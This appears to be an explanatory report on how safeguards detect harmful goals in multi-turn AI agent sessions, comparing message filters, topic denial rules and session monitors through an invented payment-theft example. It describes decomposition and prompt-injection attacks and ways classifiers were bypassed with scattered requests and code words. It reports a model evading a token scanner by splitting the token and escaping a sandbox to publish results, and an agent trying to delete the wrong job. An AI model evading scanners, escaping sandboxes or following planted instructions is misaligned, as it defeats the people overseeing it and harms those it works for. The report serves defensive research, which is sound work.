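# Detecting Unwanted Goals in Multi-Turn AI Agent Sessions

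## What an agent session is and what a safeguard can judge

An AI agent is a language model that can use outside software to read files, send emails, change records or move money, and it can continue for many steps after a single request. This creates a safety problem that question-answering chatbots mostly did not have. A user can lead an agent to a harmful result through a series of requests that each look ordinary. A stranger can also lead it there through text the agent reads, and sometimes the agent causes harm without anyone steering it. Filters that judge one message at a time can pass every message in such a series. Another safeguard, the session monitor, is a second system that reads the record of the agent's work and judges what that work is leading to.

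### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. What makes it an agent is a surrounding program, which developers call a harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the harness works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The combined text is the prompt.
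2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model produces either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software.
3. If the model has produced a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.
4. This repeats until the model writes a reply with no tool call in it. Control then goes back to the user.

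In Bolin's example, a user wants a diagram in a project's README file. The model first requests a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and appends the file's text to the prompt. The model then continues until it can report that the diagram is in the file.

Bolin calls everything from the user's message to the agent's closing reply one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. When the user writes again, the harness includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the new prompt, so the model never acts on the latest message alone. For example, the meaning of "Release it" at turn six depends on the first five turns.

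Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one query. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute. The model's prompt then differs from the full session log, so a safeguard that reads only the prompt may miss the early turns.

A session is one continuous run of the agent, from the first instruction to the last action, and the trace is its record. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a message as a triple $m_t = (s_t, r_t, c_t)$ of sender, receiver and content, where $t$ is the message's position in the trace. The trace up to position $t$ is the ordered list $\tau_t = (m_1, \ldots, m_t)$. A tool call is a message from the agent to a tool, and a tool result is the message that comes back. Other writers call the trace a "transcript" or "trajectory", and some include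 more in it. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, for example, includes the model's reasoning steps.

In Pramod and colleagues' model, the user and the agent can see the whole session history, while each tool has access only to its own exchanges with the agent. A payment system, for instance, receives an instruction to pay but not the conversation that led to it.

The trace is also limited because it records what passed between the parties, which may not match the state of the world. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome. A travel-booking agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

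### The payment example

The following example, used throughout, shows what different safeguards can and cannot detect. It is invented and kept as simple as possible. A company runs an agent for accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. Over six turns, an employee makes these requests.

| Turn | The user asks the agent to | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | list the large unpaid invoices | queries the ledger and returns a list |
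| 2 | explain how to change a supplier's bank details | describes the procedure |
| 3 | change the details for one supplier on the list | calls a tool that overwrites the account number |
| 4 | draft a confirmation of the change | writes a short letter |
| 5 | mark that supplier's invoice urgent | calls a tool that sets a flag |
| 6 | release the payment | calls a tool that sends the money |

In the harmful version, the user supplies their own account number at turn 3, and turn 6 completes a theft. This is decomposition, which means splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless.

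In a harmless version of the example, the supplier really has changed banks, and the user is a clerk updating the records and paying a bill that is due. The requests, tool calls and results are the same as in the harmful version, because an account number doesn't show who owns the account.

Real payment agents raise a similar difficulty. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that an agent that pays a vendor twice uses a genuine employee or system login, which looks to security tools like an authorised user doing an authorised task. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals cited in the article, only 11% said their systems automatically stop an agent that goes beyond its assigned work. At 38% of the organisations, a person must approve the action first, and 24% only record it.

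### Four things a safeguard can judge

A safeguard can judge a message's content by checking whether the words themselves fall into a category of unsafe material, such as threats or instructions for making weapons. It can judge whether the message's topic is one the operator has told the system not to discuss. It can judge a single action, such as whether the agent may make a particular tool call. Or it can judge the goal of the session, which is the outcome that all the steps together are working toward.

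A safeguard that judges only content, topic or individual actions has little to go on in the harmful version of the payment example. The content is polite office language. The topic is supplier payments, which the company cannot forbid because handling them is the agent's job. The actions are a change of record, an urgency flag and a payment, all of which accounts departments do every week. Only the session as a whole shows that someone looked for a large unpaid sum, changed the account it would go to, and then rushed the payment. A company can put tighter rules on the individual actions, such as requiring a second person's approval, without judging anyone's intentions.

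OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how judging an agent's actions differs from judging its goals. It describes an internal model that the company built to work alone for long periods. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rebuilt the token while its program was running, so that the complete string never passed through the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI concluded that checking whether an action is allowed is not enough for such models, and that a safeguard must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence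 of actions working toward?"

Showing a safeguard more of the trace does not by itself make it judge the session's goal, because what it reads and what it judges are separate choices. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks individual tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session so far, but judges only the next action.

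### Three sources of an unwanted goal

An unwanted goal is, roughly, an outcome that the session is working toward and that the people entitled to direct the agent have not authorised. It is sometimes hard to say who is entitled. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks in agent sessions by whether they begin with the user, the environment or the agent.

When the user is the source, the user wants the harm and often hides it behind a request that looks like ordinary business. The harmful version of the payment example is one such case.

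The environment is the source when the harmful instruction is in something the agent reads, such as an email, a file or a tool's output. This is prompt injection, in which the agent follows the planted text as if its user had written it. If the clerk is honest and asks only for a summary of new invoices, but one invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank details, the money could still end up in the wrong account.

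The agent itself is the source when it exceeds or misreads a legitimate task without anyone telling it to. This is usually called overreach. Xiong and colleagues list wrong assumptions, overly literal readings of instructions and overlooked dependencies among its typical forms. In their example, an agent sets up a graphics tool that relies on one version of a driver, then later in the session plans to install a newer version for a different job, which would break the earlier work. In a plainer case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it.

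*AgentDoG* (2026) instead uses four classes, because it separates text that the agent observes, such as a web page, from tools whose descriptions someone has tampered with. Both can carry planted instructions, so one class can cover them for most purposes. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) adds a case that is harder to classify, in which the user has a legitimate aim but does not realise that carrying out the instruction in the current situation will cause harm. In this benchmark, the agent is supposed to spot the danger on the user's behalf. Nobody wants the harm, so the case is closest to overreach, even though the agent does exactly what it was told.

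Real incidents do not always fit neatly into one category. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a training benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block its access to the outside world, then published the results. Overreach seems the better label because, although the instructions it followed came from the environment, no attacker had planted them, and breaking out of the sandbox was the model's own doing.

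The source of an unwanted goal determines what evidence a safeguard can look for. With injection or overreach, it can look for a mismatch between the agent's actions and the user's request, but with a malicious user there is no such mismatch. In the payment example, the agent does what the user requests at all six turns, so a check on whether the user authorised each action would pass every one. The safeguard has to judge instead whether the user was entitled to that outcome. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, when Anthropic reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, a model graded each session on two separate scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

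### How to measure a monitor

Monitors commonly give each session a suspicion score and flag sessions whose score reaches a threshold. In an invented example, a monitor scores nine sessions from 1 to 10. The four harmful sessions score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five harmless ones score 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1.

Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

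| Flag at or above | Harmful sessions flagged | Recall | Harmless sessions flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 6 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

A lower threshold catches more harmful sessions but also disturbs more people. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the monitor separates harmful sessions from harmless ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. For example, four harmful and five harmless sessions make 20 pairs. If the harmful session scores higher in 17 pairs and lower in the other three, the AUC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

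Small tests leave a lot of room for error even when the score is perfect. *NEXUS* (2026) reports a test on 120 sessions that its authors wrote for the purpose, 95 of them unsafe and 25 legitimate. The system's rules caught none of the unsafe sessions when it judged each turn independently. With a memory of the session, the same rules caught all 95 and flagged none of the legitimate ones. But the paper's 95% confidence interval for the share of legitimate sessions let through extends down to 86.4%, so the true false-positive rate could be above 13%.

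Error rates per action and per session are not comparable. Anthropic reports that its auto-mode classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls. If these errors were independent, a harmless session with 100 checked calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block, since $1 - 0.996^{100} \approx 0.33$.

How often a monitor's flags are right also depends on the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful. If 100 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 harmful sessions and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is right. On a benchmark where half the sessions are harmful, far more of its flags would be right. Pramod and colleagues avoid measures that depend on the base rate. They report the recall a monitor can reach with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

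A monitor that reads only the trace cannot distinguish the payment example from its twin at any threshold. The text is the same in both sessions, so apart from random variation the monitor must give them the same score and flag both or neither. On a test made entirely of such pairs, its AUC would be 0.5, however capable the underlying model. The flag may still be useful if it leads someone to check before the money leaves, but that person needs more than the log. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) notes that a record of an agent opening a file captures the action, while the assignment helps explain whether there was a reason for it. In the twin sessions even the assignment is the same, so telling them apart requires a fact from outside, such as the supplier's answer when someone calls the number the company already had on file.

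## How message-level content filters work and what they miss

A message filter is a classifier that reads one piece of text $x$ and gives it a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. The system blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold $\theta$. The filter also needs a list of harm categories that defines what counts as unsafe. Most current filters are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned for this one job.

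### From a message to a verdict

Meta's Llama Guard is a typical guard model. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, each call places the user's prompt, and optionally the assistant's reply, in a template that lists 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to abuse of a code interpreter. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The model card in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes using the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word as a score. The latest version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*, also checks images.

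Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has nine categories and three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. Controversial messages count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) measures performance in both modes with F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right and has a maximum of 100. On Aegis, a set of test prompts, the largest model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another set, it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets used different standards for what counts as unsafe, so neither mode suits both.

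Some newer guards have no fixed list. With Mistral AI's Shieldstral, the operator writes the policy as a question in ordinary language, and the model returns the probability that the answer is yes. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports that this 3-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 84.9 on text, equal to a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI guard. Small size is useful because a filter has to read every message. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a competing guard, reports median times of about 15 milliseconds for Shieldstral and 86 for Llama Guard 4.

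Filters also differ in which text they check. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which checks whether the user's request is unsafe, from response moderation, which checks whether the reply is unsafe given the prompt. The prompt matters because a reply such as "yes, that amount would be enough" is harmless if the user asked about sugar but alarming if they asked about poison.

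Anthropic's earlier safeguard against weapons-related requests used one classifier to read prompts and another to read replies alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a request through a long, harmless-looking text, and past the reply classifier by having the model answer in code words. Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which keeps checking the reply against the prompt while the model is writing. Human testers found 13 serious breaches of the old system in 695,000 queries and two of the new one in 226,000. The new system's breach rate was about half the old one's, although two breaches are too few for a precise comparison.

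In both of those attacks, the evidence was in the exchange. The prompt contained every fragment of the request and explained the code words. A classifier could find this evidence by reading more carefully or by reading both halves of the exchange together.

### The payment example, turn by turn

The Qwen3Guard report includes the full category definitions, so we can compare each message in the payment example with them. The table gives the closest category for each turn and a manual judgement of whether the definition fits.

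| Turn | The filter reads a request to | Closest category | Does the definition fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | list the large unpaid invoices | none | No |
| 2 | explain how to change a supplier's bank details | non-violent illegal acts | No, this is an ordinary office procedure |
| 3 | change one supplier's details | personally identifiable information | Doubtful: the message contains an account number, but nothing marks it as an unauthorised disclosure |
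| 4 | draft a confirmation | none | No |
| 5 | mark an invoice urgent | none | No |
| 6 | release the payment | non-violent illegal acts | No, the message gives no advice on stealing |

Only turn 3 might trigger the filter, and if it did, the filter would also flag the honest clerk. Turn 6 completes the theft, but it is among the plainest messages in the session. The category that includes stealing covers content "providing guidance or advice" for illegal activities, and an instruction to pay a bill doesn't provide guidance or advice.

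An operator could fill this gap in the categories by having a guard like Shieldstral check whether a message helps divert money to the wrong account. But turn 6 would still contain only a request to release a payment.

### What a single message leaves out

Pramod and colleagues define decomposition formally. A user has a harmful goal $h$ and splits it into requests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ such that

$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \nvDash h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

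The symbol $\models$ here means "is enough to achieve". All the requests together achieve the goal, and no single request does. In their benchmark, $k$ runs from three to thirteen, with a median of seven.

A message-level filter sees only the latest message $m_t$, and the probability of the harmful goal given that message alone, $P(h \mid m_t)$, is close to 0. Given the earlier trace as well, the probability $P(h \mid \tau_{t-1}, m_t)$ can approach 1. In the payment example, the harmless twin keeps this second probability lower, but it is still higher than the probability given turn 6 alone.

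A better classifier cannot close this gap. Suppose payment agents receive the message "release the payment" 10,000 times, and ten of those messages complete a theft. As with the twin sessions, identical text must get the same score, and the most accurate score is 0.001. A threshold at or below 0.001 blocks all 10,000 payments, and a higher one blocks none. A larger model or more training data could bring the score closer to 0.001 but could not distinguish the ten thefts from the other payments.

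Retraining helps when the harm is in the text and the filter has not learned to recognise it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that the security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026. Over the next three months, the company selected six kinds of threat that the guard was missing. Three hid a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese, and three involved harms that the guard did not yet cover, such as help with gambling. The company trained new versions on them one after another. No such training set exists for "release the payment", because the harmful and harmless examples would be identical.

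Real decompositions often don't fit the formal definition exactly. In many of the sessions that Pramod and colleagues generated, the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the last one. Even a monitor that saw only the agent's current message reached an AUC of 0.90 on their decomposition sessions. The payment example is harder to detect because every step is routine.

### Glukhov's argument about limits in principle

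Message-level filters lack context. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that any filter that judges text by its meaning also faces limits in principle. They describe a filter as a rule that passes any text in a set $P$ of permissible texts and replaces any other text, for example with a refusal. The filter is semantic if membership of $P$ depends on what the text means, and syntactic if it depends on surface features, such as whether the text contains banned words.

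Part of Glukhov and colleagues' argument concerns code written by language models, because a filter may need to know what that code would do. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Being malware is such a property, so no filter can be right about every program. However, the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, and they accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers. It also shows only that undecidable cases exist, and an attacker may not be able to find them.

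Their argument about encoded replies does apply to texts of limited length. It has three premises:

1. Encoding does not change whether a text is permissible. If a text is forbidden, its encoded version is forbidden too, provided the recipient can decode it.
2. The model can apply any code that the user describes.
3. The filter sees only the model's output and does not know which codes the user can decode.

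Suppose the filter permits at least one text and forbids at least one other. Some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The model could have produced the permitted text by encoding the forbidden one (second premise), and the filter cannot rule this out (third premise), so it must forbid the permitted text too (first premise). The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything. $P$ is therefore either the empty set or the set of all texts up to the maximum length.

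The conclusion follows if a filter must guarantee that nothing forbidden gets through. But ordinary filters only need to catch most harmful texts at an acceptable false-positive rate, and the proof does not establish how often they succeed.

The second premise is also only partly true of real models. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while using two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attacker who uses such a code therefore gets a less capable model, though the difference between the two results suggests that someone could find a code that reduces accuracy less.

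The third premise fails for an exchange classifier, because the classifier can read the user's instructions for the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge in a fuller version of the paper, *Position* (2024), that the strict impossibility result does not cover filters that read inputs and outputs together. The result also does not cover filters that read only inputs, or methods that examine the model's internal states.

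*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a later result that does apply to input filters. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. If such puzzles exist, an attacker can hide an instruction in one that the model has time to solve but a much faster filter does not. The result doesn't rule out a filter that uses as much computation as the model, but running one on every message would take a lot of computing power.

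Glukhov and colleagues' remaining argument is closest to the payment example. They describe a mosaic prompt, in which the user collects permissible pieces $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ and combines them using a known structure $S$ into a forbidden whole, $w = S(\{e_1, \ldots, e_n\})$. Several parts of ransomware, for instance, are ordinary functions that a programmer might request for honest reasons. If the user requests each piece in a separate conversation, a filter can check that every piece is permissible without ever receiving the assembled program.

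This requires a user who already knows the structure and which pieces to request. Every forbidden text consists of permissible letters, but a model that supplies letters does not help someone who does not know what to spell. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a tool receiving the model's outputs may be unable to combine them. But in the payment example, the company's ledger stores the account number from turn 3 and the payment system uses it at turn 6, so the user does not need to assemble anything.

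A follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), proposes that developers assess how much a reply helps someone infer forbidden information, even when the reply is harmless on its own. It also concludes that proper defences of this kind will make models less useful to honest users.

### Giving the filter the conversation history

An operator can partly address this problem by showing the filter earlier messages from the same session. Qwen3Guard's template already includes the preceding dialogue, but its verdict covers only the user's latest query or the assistant's latest reply.

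*TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several turns, adapts Llama Guard 3 by giving it the full conversation and new instructions. The instructions tell the guard to consider "what the cumulative intent is building toward", and to call a harmless-looking message unsafe if the conversation is heading toward harmful content.

The history supplies whatever missing information the trace contains. At turn 6 of the payment example, the filter's input now includes the change of account number three turns earlier. Whether this affects the verdict depends on the filter's categories. The six turns still contain no advice on stealing, no threat and no abuse, so a filter that applied Qwen3Guard's definitions faithfully could process the whole session and pass it. To catch the theft, it would have to judge the session's outcome instead of its content.

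Classifiers that assess whole conversations can catch some of what message-level filters miss. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that labels each conversation for both harmful intent and harmful content, and counts it as harmful if either is present. The system checks one harm category at a time, so it can only flag an intention that fits a listed category.

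Prompt injection shows the difference between content and outcome most clearly. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that read the whole history and judged the requests in it. Its AUC was 0.96 on decomposition but only 0.52, close to guessing, on injection. In their injection test, the harmful and harmless sessions both contain the planted instruction and differ in whether the agent follows it, so a monitor has to look at what the agent did. The guard model Qwen3Guard also has no category for an agent that obeys a planted request. Its closest category, jailbreak, applies only to inputs and describes attempts to override the model's instructions. *StepGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of only 19.1 for Qwen3Guard on three benchmarks of agent traces.

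### Where a message filter is enough

A message filter doesn't need the conversation history when a single message is enough to achieve the harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues call this direct harm and write it as $c_i \models h$, where $c_i$ is the content of the message and $h$ is the harmful goal. For example, a reply might contain working instructions for a weapon. Because the harm is in the text, a filter can block the reply before it reaches the user. One version of Qwen3Guard checks each token, or fragment of text, as the model produces it, so it can interrupt a reply partway through.

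Anthropic's exchange classifiers target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a single detailed answer could be dangerous. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. But expert testers had found such techniques for an earlier version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

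A payment agent can use a message filter too. If the employee wrote at turn 2 that the new account was their own and asked how to hide the change from the supplier, that message alone would fit the filter's category for illegal acts. The filter could then stop the session before any record changed.

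## How topic-based denial policies work and where they fail

A denied topic is a subject, described in a sentence or two, that an operator forbids an AI system to discuss. A bank might let its assistant explain how to open an account but forbid investment advice. Message filters with fixed harm categories don't usually cover investment advice, so the bank has to write its own description of the subject. A classifier then compares each message with the description and blocks the ones that match. This helps keep a chatbot to its job, but it is a poor way to stop an agent from pursuing an unwanted goal, because a session can lead to a harmful result while staying on ordinary topics.

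### Writing a denied topic in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is a service for running language models from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Its Guardrails feature includes denied topics. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, the operator fills in three fields for each topic:

- **Name:** a noun or phrase, such as "Investment Advice".
- **Definition:** a short summary of the subject. AWS's example covers "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations about the management or allocation of funds or assets" with the aim of making a return.
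- **Sample phrases (optional):** up to five examples of up to 100 characters each, such as "Should I invest in gold?"

According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, a topic definition can have up to 200 characters if the operator chooses the Classic tier, or 1,000 with the Standard tier. The Standard tier also supports more languages and checks text inside code. One guardrail can hold at most 30 topics, according to AWS's *GuardrailTopicPolicy*. Every topic must have the type "DENY", so an operator cannot use the feature to list subjects that the agent may discuss.

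The operator can switch the check on or off separately for prompts and responses, and choose what happens when it finds a match. AWS's *GuardrailTopicConfig* describes two settings. "BLOCK" replaces the text with a message the operator wrote in advance. "NONE" lets the text through and only reports the detection.

### What a definition should leave out

AWS advises operators not to include instructions, negative definitions, exceptions or named entities in a topic definition. These restrictions are minor for a chatbot, but they exclude most of the rules an operator would want for an agent.

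AWS advises against writing a topic definition as an instruction, such as "Block all contents associated to cryptocurrency", because the classifier compares text with a subject and needs a description of that subject. But rules for agents are often instructions about conduct, such as "don't change a supplier's bank details until someone has phoned the supplier". A topic can cover conversations about bank details, but not the condition about the phone call. AWS's own *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* defines a sample topic with an instruction, "Avoid mentioning songs that are from the heavy metal genre of music." The guardrail still blocks a request for heavy metal songs in the sample output, so an instruction may do no harm in an easy case.

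A negative definition is one like "All contents except medical information". This is often the most natural rule to write for an agent. The company in the payment example can easily say what its agent is for, but it can't list everything the agent shouldn't do. Without a rule like "everything except accounts payable", it has to pick up to 30 forbidden subjects and hope that no other subject causes trouble.

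Exceptions matter because an agent's permissions usually depend on circumstances. The company might want to forbid discussion of fraud except for fraud prevention, or changes to bank details unless they are approved. Guard models that accept an operator's own rules seem to handle such policies poorly. The benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026) gives a model a conversation and a policy, and the model must list every rule the conversation breaks. Guards with configurable policies were competitive only on the easiest of three levels. Their performance fell sharply on the other two, which involve interdependent rules and unfamiliar frameworks.

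AWS also advises against topics such as "statements that mention competitor Y", and directs operators to use other filters for particular words and for personal information. But in a payment system, the most important fact is often who receives the money, and a word filter could block a thief's account number only if the company already knew the account was a thief's.

### Rules that list permitted topics

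An operator can instead describe what the agent is allowed to discuss. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open library for adding safety checks to AI applications, the operator does this by writing a prompt that sets out the agent's role and limits in ordinary language. NVIDIA's *Topic Control* gives the example of a customer service agent that must respond only to relevant queries and must not answer questions unrelated to company policies. AWS tells operators to avoid negative rules like the second one.

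A model with 8 billion parameters then reads the prompt and the conversation and outputs "on-topic" or "off-topic". The prompt can also forbid particular subjects. In an NVIDIA example, the prompt forbids talk about travel, the user asks for the most popular beach in Barcelona, and the model outputs "off-topic".

A list of forbidden topics lets through requests that nobody foresaw. If someone asks the payment agent to search employees' medical records, a list of 30 forbidden finance topics won't block the request, but a rule that permits only accounts payable will. That rule may also block legitimate work at the edge of the job, such as translating a letter from a supplier.

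A permitted-topic rule also works only if the agent's job has clear limits. If the job is to help employees with whatever they are doing, almost nothing is off topic. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), which describes classifiers trained to detect off-topic prompts, acknowledges that "off-topic" is difficult to apply when instructions are very open-ended.

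NVIDIA's model receives the earlier conversation but classifies only the user's last message as on or off topic. The documented setup runs on user input, so it doesn't check the agent's replies or tool calls. In the payment example, all six requests belong to accounts payable, so "release the payment" at turn 6 is on topic, and the history doesn't change that verdict.

### A "payment fraud" topic for the payment example

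Suppose the company adds a denied topic to its Bedrock guardrail to prevent the theft. The following invented topic fits within the Classic tier's limits and follows AWS's advice:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Payment fraud |
| Definition | Questions, guidance or statements about obtaining or diverting company payments by deception, including false invoices, fake suppliers and unauthorised changes to bank details. |
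| Sample phrases | "How can I get a supplier's payment sent to my own account?" "Write an invoice for work that nobody did." |

None of the thief's six requests fits this definition. Turns 2 and 3 come closest because they concern changes to bank details, but the definition covers only unauthorised changes, and nothing in the text shows that this change is unauthorised. The agent's replies (a list of invoices, a description of a procedure, a short letter) don't fit either. A real classifier might still flag turn 3 by mistake, but it would then flag the honest clerk too.

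Now suppose a colleague in the audit department asks the agent, "How can we stop someone from changing a supplier's bank details to steal a payment?" The guardrail blocks the question because it is about diverting payments by deception, which fits the definition. It has let the thief through and blocked someone trying to prevent the theft. Both results follow from applying the definition correctly, so a more accurate classifier would not help.

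The company could try to fix the definition in several ways:

- It could limit the topic to requests for help with committing fraud. The colleague's question would then pass, but so would the thief's requests, since the thief never asks for help with fraud.
- It could add an exception for fraud prevention. AWS advises against exceptions, and a dishonest user could present a question about how to commit fraud as a question about preventing it.
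- It could deny the much broader topic of changes to supplier bank details. This would catch the thief at turn 2 or 3, but also every clerk with a real change to make. If the company wants that result, it can simply take the tool away from the agent.

A topic rule checks what a text is about, but a goal is an outcome someone is trying to bring about. The rule can therefore detect a harmful goal only if pursuing it requires someone to mention the topic. This is often true with a chatbot. A person who wants instructions for making a poison has to ask about poison, and the chatbot has to write about it. The connection is weaker with an agent that has tools, because the agent can carry out an act that nobody has described, such as stealing money in a session where no one mentions theft.

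Real users are often less careful than the thief in the payment example, and a topic rule can catch those who state their purpose openly. Pramod and colleagues found that a monitor reading only the current message did fairly well on their decomposition sessions, which suggests that such slips are common, at least in generated test data. But a rule that depends on these slips offers little protection against someone who knows the rule exists.

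### Goals that appear only in tool calls

A topic rule also can't detect anything in text that it never receives. AWS's documentation lists which parts of an agent's traffic a guardrail evaluates when an application uses Converse, Bedrock's standard interface for conversations. The following table applies that list to the payment agent:

| Part of the traffic | Example | Does the guardrail evaluate it? |
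|---|---|---|
| User messages | "Release the payment" | Yes |
| The model's written replies | the confirmation letter | Yes |
| System prompt | the company's standing instructions | Only if the operator marks it for checking |
| Tool definitions | the description of the payment tool | No |
| Tool-call arguments | the new account number | No |
| Tool results | the text of an invoice | No |

AWS's table lists "Yes" for system prompts, but AWS explains later on the page that the guardrail skips a system prompt unless the operator puts it in a special block. If the operator uses the same block to mark any text in ordinary messages, the guardrail generally ignores all the unmarked message text. AWS suggests using this to check only the newest message in a conversation, but then the topic rule isn't applied to earlier turns.

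These gaps matter in the injection version of the payment example, where an honest clerk asks for a summary and one invoice contains a hidden instruction. The agent receives the invoice as a tool result, calls the tool that overwrites the account number, and then writes an ordinary summary for the clerk. The guardrail evaluates the clerk's request and the summary, which are both harmless. It does not evaluate the hidden instruction or the new account number, and rewording the topic cannot change that.

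AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* warns that tool parameters "pass through unchecked" when guardrails cover only the model. The article gives sample code for hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in the agent loop. One hook sends a tool call's arguments to the guardrail before the tool runs, and cancels the call if the guardrail rejects them. Another sends the tool's result to the guardrail before the agent reads it.

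Checking results could help catch the planted instruction, because it is ordinary text that a topic can match. A topic about changing bank details would probably match it, but would also match invoices from honest suppliers that have changed banks.

Checking arguments is less promising. The sample code sends each text argument to the guardrail separately and skips numeric arguments. For the call at turn 3, the guardrail might therefore receive a supplier's reference code in one check and an account number in the next, and neither string has a topic to classify. An operator could instead combine the tool's name and arguments into a sentence, such as "change the bank details of supplier 114 to this account", to give the classifier a topic, but an honest change would produce the same sentence. *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) shows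 that operators can also use guardrail checks as conditions in rules for individual tool calls.

### How accurate topic rules are

A brief search found no independent tests of Bedrock's denied topics. The nearest figures come from *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of test cases based on written safety policies. Bedrock's guardrail had an average false-positive rate of 15.4% on cases based on rules from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, with rates from 2.2% to 31.4% depending on the type of risk. The average was 10.9% on cases based on US Treasury rules. These figures are for "Bedrock Guardrail" in general and may reflect its other filters, so they are only a rough guide to how often denied topics block harmless messages.

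There is more evidence about permitted-topic rules, although much of it comes from NVIDIA, which sells them. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) describes the research behind the company's topic-control model. The researchers generated 1,080 conversations in nine fields and inserted user messages that strayed from the assigned task. They then trained models to refuse those messages and continue with the others. For the hardest test, two experts wrote 100 off-topic messages for 20 conversations about banking, a field the researchers had kept out of the training data.

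| Model | Off-topic messages refused | On-topic messages wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no special training | 52.5% | 0.3% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, trained | 81.0% | 0.5% |
| 43-billion-parameter model, trained on GPT-4's examples | 74.7% | 0.5% |
| 43-billion-parameter model, trained on Mixtral's examples | 94.9% | 3.3% |

The model that caught the most off-topic messages also refused legitimate ones most often. If errors were independent, a harmless session with six requests would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrong refusal at a rate of 3.3% per request, and about a 3% chance at 0.5%.

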